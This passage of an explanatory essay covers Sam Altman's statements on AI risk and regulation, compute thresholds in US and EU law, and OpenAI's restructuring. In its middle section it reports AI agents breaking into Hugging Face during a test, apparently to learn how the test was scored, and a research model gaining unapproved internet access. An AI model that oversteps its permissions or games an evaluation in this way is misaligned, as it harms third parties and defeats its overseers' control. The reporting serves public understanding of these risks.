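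The same reader pointed out that misuse and misalignment can overlap. Suppose a thief steals a model and runs it recklessly, and the model then acts in ways the thief never intended. OpenAI might call that misuse, but the misalignment would cause the catastrophe.

Altman's comments to Bartlett about risk do not appear to have spread as widely as "lights out" did. The articles that followed the interview were about his difficulty eating out, though some of his remarks on risk may have reached people through the TikTok account that The Logan Bartlett Show uses for clips.

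### The departures of Sutskever and Leike

Bartlett recorded the interview a day before the week's biggest safety story, so he could not ask about it. On 14 May Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, announced that he was leaving. Jan Leike, who led the Superalignment team with him, soon did the same. The news came during Google's annual developer conference, and ThursdAI's host suspected in *OpenAI GPT-4o, Google IO recap, LLama3 hackathon, Yi 1.5, Nous Hermes Merge* that OpenAI had timed it to take attention from Google.

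Leike gave his reasons in a series of public posts on 17 May. The host Nathan Labenz recounts in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Safety Team Exodus* that Leike had fundamental disagreements with OpenAI's leadership and had struggled to get the resources his team needed, including computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by the summer of 2023. Leike also wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do, and said it was committed to doing it.

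Miller brought up the departures because of a rumour that the safety researchers had left after concluding that AI was not risky. She took Altman's words to Bartlett as proof that the rumour was wrong. Leike's explanation is better evidence against it, since he thought OpenAI was doing too little about the risk. His complaint is also compatible with everything Altman told Bartlett, because a chief executive can sincerely believe in catastrophic risks and still give the people working on them too little computing power.

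### Persuasion, the Hugging Face break-in and the pauses

By October 2025 Altman was more worried about AI changing people's beliefs without anyone planning it than about an intentional takeover, according to the summary of his interview on Conversations with Tyler. This fits what he told Loizos about unintended harm, but iterative deployment could fail to catch such persuasion. If a model nudged hundreds of millions of people slightly in one direction, each conversation could look harmless. Users spotted the flattery in GPT-4o because it was crude, but a subtler bias might go unnoticed through several generations of models.

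In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Altman had named AI hacking into computer systems as one of the dangers in 2023. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Altman was right that AI could do harm without turning evil. But this was not misuse either, since nobody had told the agents to break into the company. It was closer to what the safety researchers he had criticised feared, that a capable system would pursue a goal by means its developer never approved.

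The break-in also exposed a gap in the case for iterative deployment, which concerns what happens after a developer releases a model, but these agents did their damage during testing. On the other hand, OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot", which fits the argument's prediction of early, repairable failures that make developers change course.

OpenAI did slow down, announcing on 18 August a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, as Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. On 3 September Altman said that "it has all gone quite well so far", but that the challenge grows as models become more capable (Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026)). He also told Axios that "doomerism" in pursuit of power or a worldview was really bad, and that blind optimism was bad too (*Altman raises stakes on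 government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026)). In mid-September he said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves (Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026)).

Five days after Fortune published that remark, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. The pause lasted until 1 October. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI says it now trains such models without live internet access, uses its strongest models to look for weaknesses in the containment, and can halt a job's output within 35 seconds.

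These pauses are good evidence for Altman's claim that OpenAI learns from failures and will wait while it fixes them. They are weaker evidence that it applies those lessons to later work, because the September incident came only a month after the company had announced its first pause. Stopping for eleven days also sets OpenAI back fairly little, and it has yet to face a fault that takes a year to fix while its competitors continue.

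## What did Altman say about regulation and OpenAI's structure?

Altman told Bartlett that "Regulation has net been really bad for technology". Miller writes in AI with Allie that she was surprised he said it so boldly. Altman then conceded that people might feel differently once AI passed some threshold. The Logan Bartlett Show's chapter list gives ethics and regulation two and a quarter minutes, so he had little time to specify the threshold.

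The two statements are consistent if one fills in the unstated reasoning. Most technologies do limited harm, which people can fix afterwards. Lawmakers who act early know little about the technology, so their rules tend to do more harm than they prevent. But waiting is unsafe when the harm could be a catastrophe, which nobody can fix. Rules should therefore apply only to systems powerful enough to cause one.

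Altman's claim about past regulation is doubtful. Miller reports no evidence from Altman to support it, and one of Altman's own comparisons counts against it. He has said more than once that people board aircraft without worrying about safety, but they can do so largely because regulators certify aircraft before airlines fly them.

### What the threshold was meant to measure

Altman had explained the threshold a few days earlier on All-In, a podcast hosted by four technology investors. Recall's *In conversation with Sam Altman* (2024) dates the episode to 11 May. According to Swell AI's *Transcript for In conversation with Sam Altman*, he expected the most advanced systems to become capable of "significant global harm" in the not-too-distant future. His examples were a system that could keep improving itself and one that could design and deploy a biological weapon on its own. He wanted an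 international agency to make sure such systems went through safety testing. He wasn't worried about harm on this scale from models of GPT-4's strength.

The threshold was based on what a model could do, even if nobody planned to use it that way. Altman disliked proposals for officials to audit a developer's source code and model weights, and preferred tests of a model's outputs. He also preferred an agency to detailed legislation, because he thought any rules written into law would be wrong within 12 months. He worried about individual states passing their own laws, which is how most American law on AI safety has since come about.

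One host raised the charge of regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep newcomers out. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley had made this charge in a talk that Fortune (2023) covered. Gurley described how Verizon and Comcast had lobbied Pennsylvania's legislature for bills that protected them from upstarts such as Tropos, then said of Altman, "He wants regulation, too." On All-In, Altman answered that he would accept a rule covering only models trained on computers that cost more than $10 billion, or even $100 billion, a threshold no startup would come near.

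That is a good answer on behalf of small startups, but it invites the complaint that the rules would be too lax. The journalist Kevin Drum's blog, Jabberwocking, quotes an OpenAI statement that developers should be free to build models below "a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. Drum reckoned that the superintelligence OpenAI did want to regulate was the better part of 20 years away, and called the proposal pie in the sky. His timetable now looks much too long, but he was right that a threshold high enough to spare every startup may also spare OpenAI for years.

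### Should the law measure size?

Miller thinks regulation should depend on a model's risk, capabilities, uses, access to data and consequences. She objects to rules based on model size because better algorithms could make small models powerful, and an AI agent may combine several models that are each below the size threshold. She and Altman disagree less than it appears, since he also wanted to measure capability and offered the cost of the computers only as a stand-in for it.

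California governor Gavin Newsom made much the same objection in September 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that applied only to very large and expensive models. He said it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, through its policy newsletter a16z, argues for regulating harmful use and warns that companies will find ways around any threshold. It also points out that powerful open models are available from abroad, where American rules don't apply. The firm invests in AI startups, so it has an interest in light rules for developers.

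Regulating AI by use is also a problem, because a developer releasing a general-purpose model doesn't know how people will use it. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to write different rules for different uses. Senator Mazie Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or produce material for election fraud.

The best argument for size is that a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will take before it starts, but can test for dangerous abilities only once there is a model to test. Size also tracks ability fairly well. In his written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Sam Altman*, Altman (2025) said that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, which would mean that each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence.

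But thresholds that count only training leave out the "and run" part. OpenAI had by then shown that a model can also become more capable by doing more computing while it answers. Better training methods also make a fixed threshold less useful. If the computing needed to reach a given ability fell by two thirds every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train could be matched two years later by one that took about 10²⁵. Regulators can therefore reasonably use size to decide which models to examine first, provided they update the threshold, but being smaller doesn't show that a model is safe.

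### The Senate hearings of 2023 and 2025

Altman called for much more regulation in 2023 than he did with Bartlett. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which reforms they would make, Altman proposed a new agency that would license AI projects "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke those licences. He also wanted audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it can copy itself and escape. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*, he told Hirono that licensing was for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, and not for the models available then. GeekWire (2023) contrasted him with earlier technology leaders and reported that he wanted oversight to focus on the few companies able to train the largest models, including his own.

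Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025. His written testimony was mostly about data centres, energy and American leadership, and did not call for a licence or a regulator. When Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", Altman said it would be "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes this answer as rejecting proposals that developers vet their systems before release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, asked in response whether OpenAI was planning not to vet its own systems.

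That is a little unfair, because Cruz had asked about government approval, and a company can test a model without anyone's permission to release it. But licensing, the central proposal of Altman's 2023 testimony, is a form of prior approval, so he had reversed himself on it.

Altman still supported some regulation. Asked whether self-regulation was enough, he said no and that "some policy is good", but that he had become more afraid of policy going too far "as I've learned more about how the world works". He agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set AI standards, he was the only one who did not say yes. "I don't think we need it," he said. "It can be helpful."

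Altman's forecasts make it hard to believe that he had kept the same view and simply thought AI had not reached the threshold. In 2023 he wanted a licensing agency for a technology that might be far off. By 2025 he was confident that OpenAI would reach AGI during President Trump's time in office, which ends in January 2029. New agencies take years to set up, so the case for starting had, if anything, become stronger. The emphasis on competition with China had changed, and so had the politics of Washington, where the committee's chairman now treated regulation as the main threat.

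The Bartlett interview falls almost exactly between the 2023 and 2025 hearings, and contains both the threshold from the first and the suspicion of regulation from the second. Altman has since moved further towards the latter. In 2026 SiliconANGLE reported that he disagreed with Amodei's calls for more government regulation, on the same grounds of liberty that he used to defend open models.

### Thresholds in the law

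Lawmakers have since written thresholds into several laws, most of them based on the amount of computation used to train a model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act add a second threshold based on the company's revenue. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the duties and fines in New York's law, and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, August 2026) covers the European Union's new powers.

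| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Largest fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations; further duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
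| EU AI Act, with fines for general-purpose models since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For example, a large developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue might train a model with a trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, or 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ in total. That is just over the American threshold and twelve times the European one, so all three laws would apply in full. A violation in California could cost the company $1 million, or 0.01 per cent of its revenue, while the EU could fine it $300 million.

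A small developer with $20 million in revenue trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 7.2 × 10²³ operations, which is less than 1 per cent of the American threshold and about 7 per cent of the European one. None of the duties in the table apply to the company, though the EU still requires some documentation from it. If it trained the larger model instead, California would require it to report critical incidents but not to have a safety framework, because its revenue is too low.

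Altman's cost threshold would be much more lenient than California's. If each chip costs $40,000 to install and does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a $10 billion computer would have 250,000 chips and would pass 10²⁶ operations in under twelve days. Developers could train many models that California covers before they owned a computer expensive enough for Altman's rule to apply.

The EU's version partly meets Miller's objection. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is only presumed to pose systemic risk. The developer can argue that it doesn't, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model because of its capabilities or reach. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a model. The laws are closer to what Altman told Bartlett than to what he had asked the Senate for a year earlier.

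### The "new structure"

Apart from any legal controls, Altman and his co-founders, who included Elon Musk, had tried to control OpenAI from within by founding it in 2015 as a nonprofit, with no shareholders to pay. Donations could not cover the cost of the computers it needed, so in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, which could take investors' money but remained under the nonprofit board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on $10 million. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit.

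Altman took no equity in OpenAI. He explained on the All-In podcast that the board needed a majority of directors with no financial interest in the company. By May 2024 he regretted the decision because people kept looking for a hidden motive. He said, roughly, that he wished he had taken equity so he never had to answer the question of why he hadn't.

He told Bartlett that OpenAI was "close" to being able to talk about a new structure. According to Miller, he seemed about to say "a few months" but changed it to "this year, we'll be ready to talk about it". She connected the remark with the changes to the board since his dismissal in November 2023. Her reading is understandable, since he had said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Sam Altman*) that a nonprofit's directors "don't really answer to anyone but themselves", and that OpenAI should perhaps have thought more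 about this feature of its structure.

Altman almost certainly meant OpenAI's corporate form, though, rather than its board. The company had already announced its new directors, so he had no reason to be evasive about them. On 27 December 2024, four days before his deadline, OpenAI published a plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the corporation but would no longer control it. The two readings overlap, because the corporate form determines whom the directors answer to.

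Former employees, academics and others asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. In May 2025, after talks with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Three days later, at the Senate hearing, Senator Bernie Moreno thanked Altman for sticking to the principles of nonprofit status.

OpenAI completed the change on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. This stake was worth $130 billion at a valuation of about $500 billion. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. Later sales of new shares dilute these percentages. Altman received no shares in the restructuring.

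The Foundation owns only about a quarter of the shares, but it appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. The attorneys general obtained a commitment that the directors will consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model.

### Objections, and Musk's lawsuit

Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen doubt that the Foundation's control means much in practice, because nearly all of its directors also sit on the company's board. People who have just approved a product as company directors are poorly placed to overrule themselves as directors of the charity. OpenAI replies that the Foundation's powers are legally binding and that the attorneys general can enforce the commitments it made to them. That protects against an open breach of the rules, but it helps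 less if the directors get used to seeing things the company's way.

The end of the profit caps is a separate complaint. Under the old arrangement, if AGI made OpenAI extremely valuable, most of the gain beyond the caps would have gone to the nonprofit. Now the Foundation gets about a quarter, plus a warrant for more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI argued that investors would not provide enough money without ordinary shares, and that a successful company would make the charity very rich. Both claims may be true, but the public has still given up the largest share of the gains from AGI, which OpenAI was founded to prepare for.

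Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and others had taken his donations for a charity and then turned the charity into a business for private gain. OpenAI answered that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control in 2017, and was now trying to slow down a competitor of his AI company, xAI. In March 2025, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while the case went on.

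The trial opened in Oakland in spring 2026, and in May the jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late. The judge accepted the finding, and Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about timing, it did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed the purpose he gave it money for.
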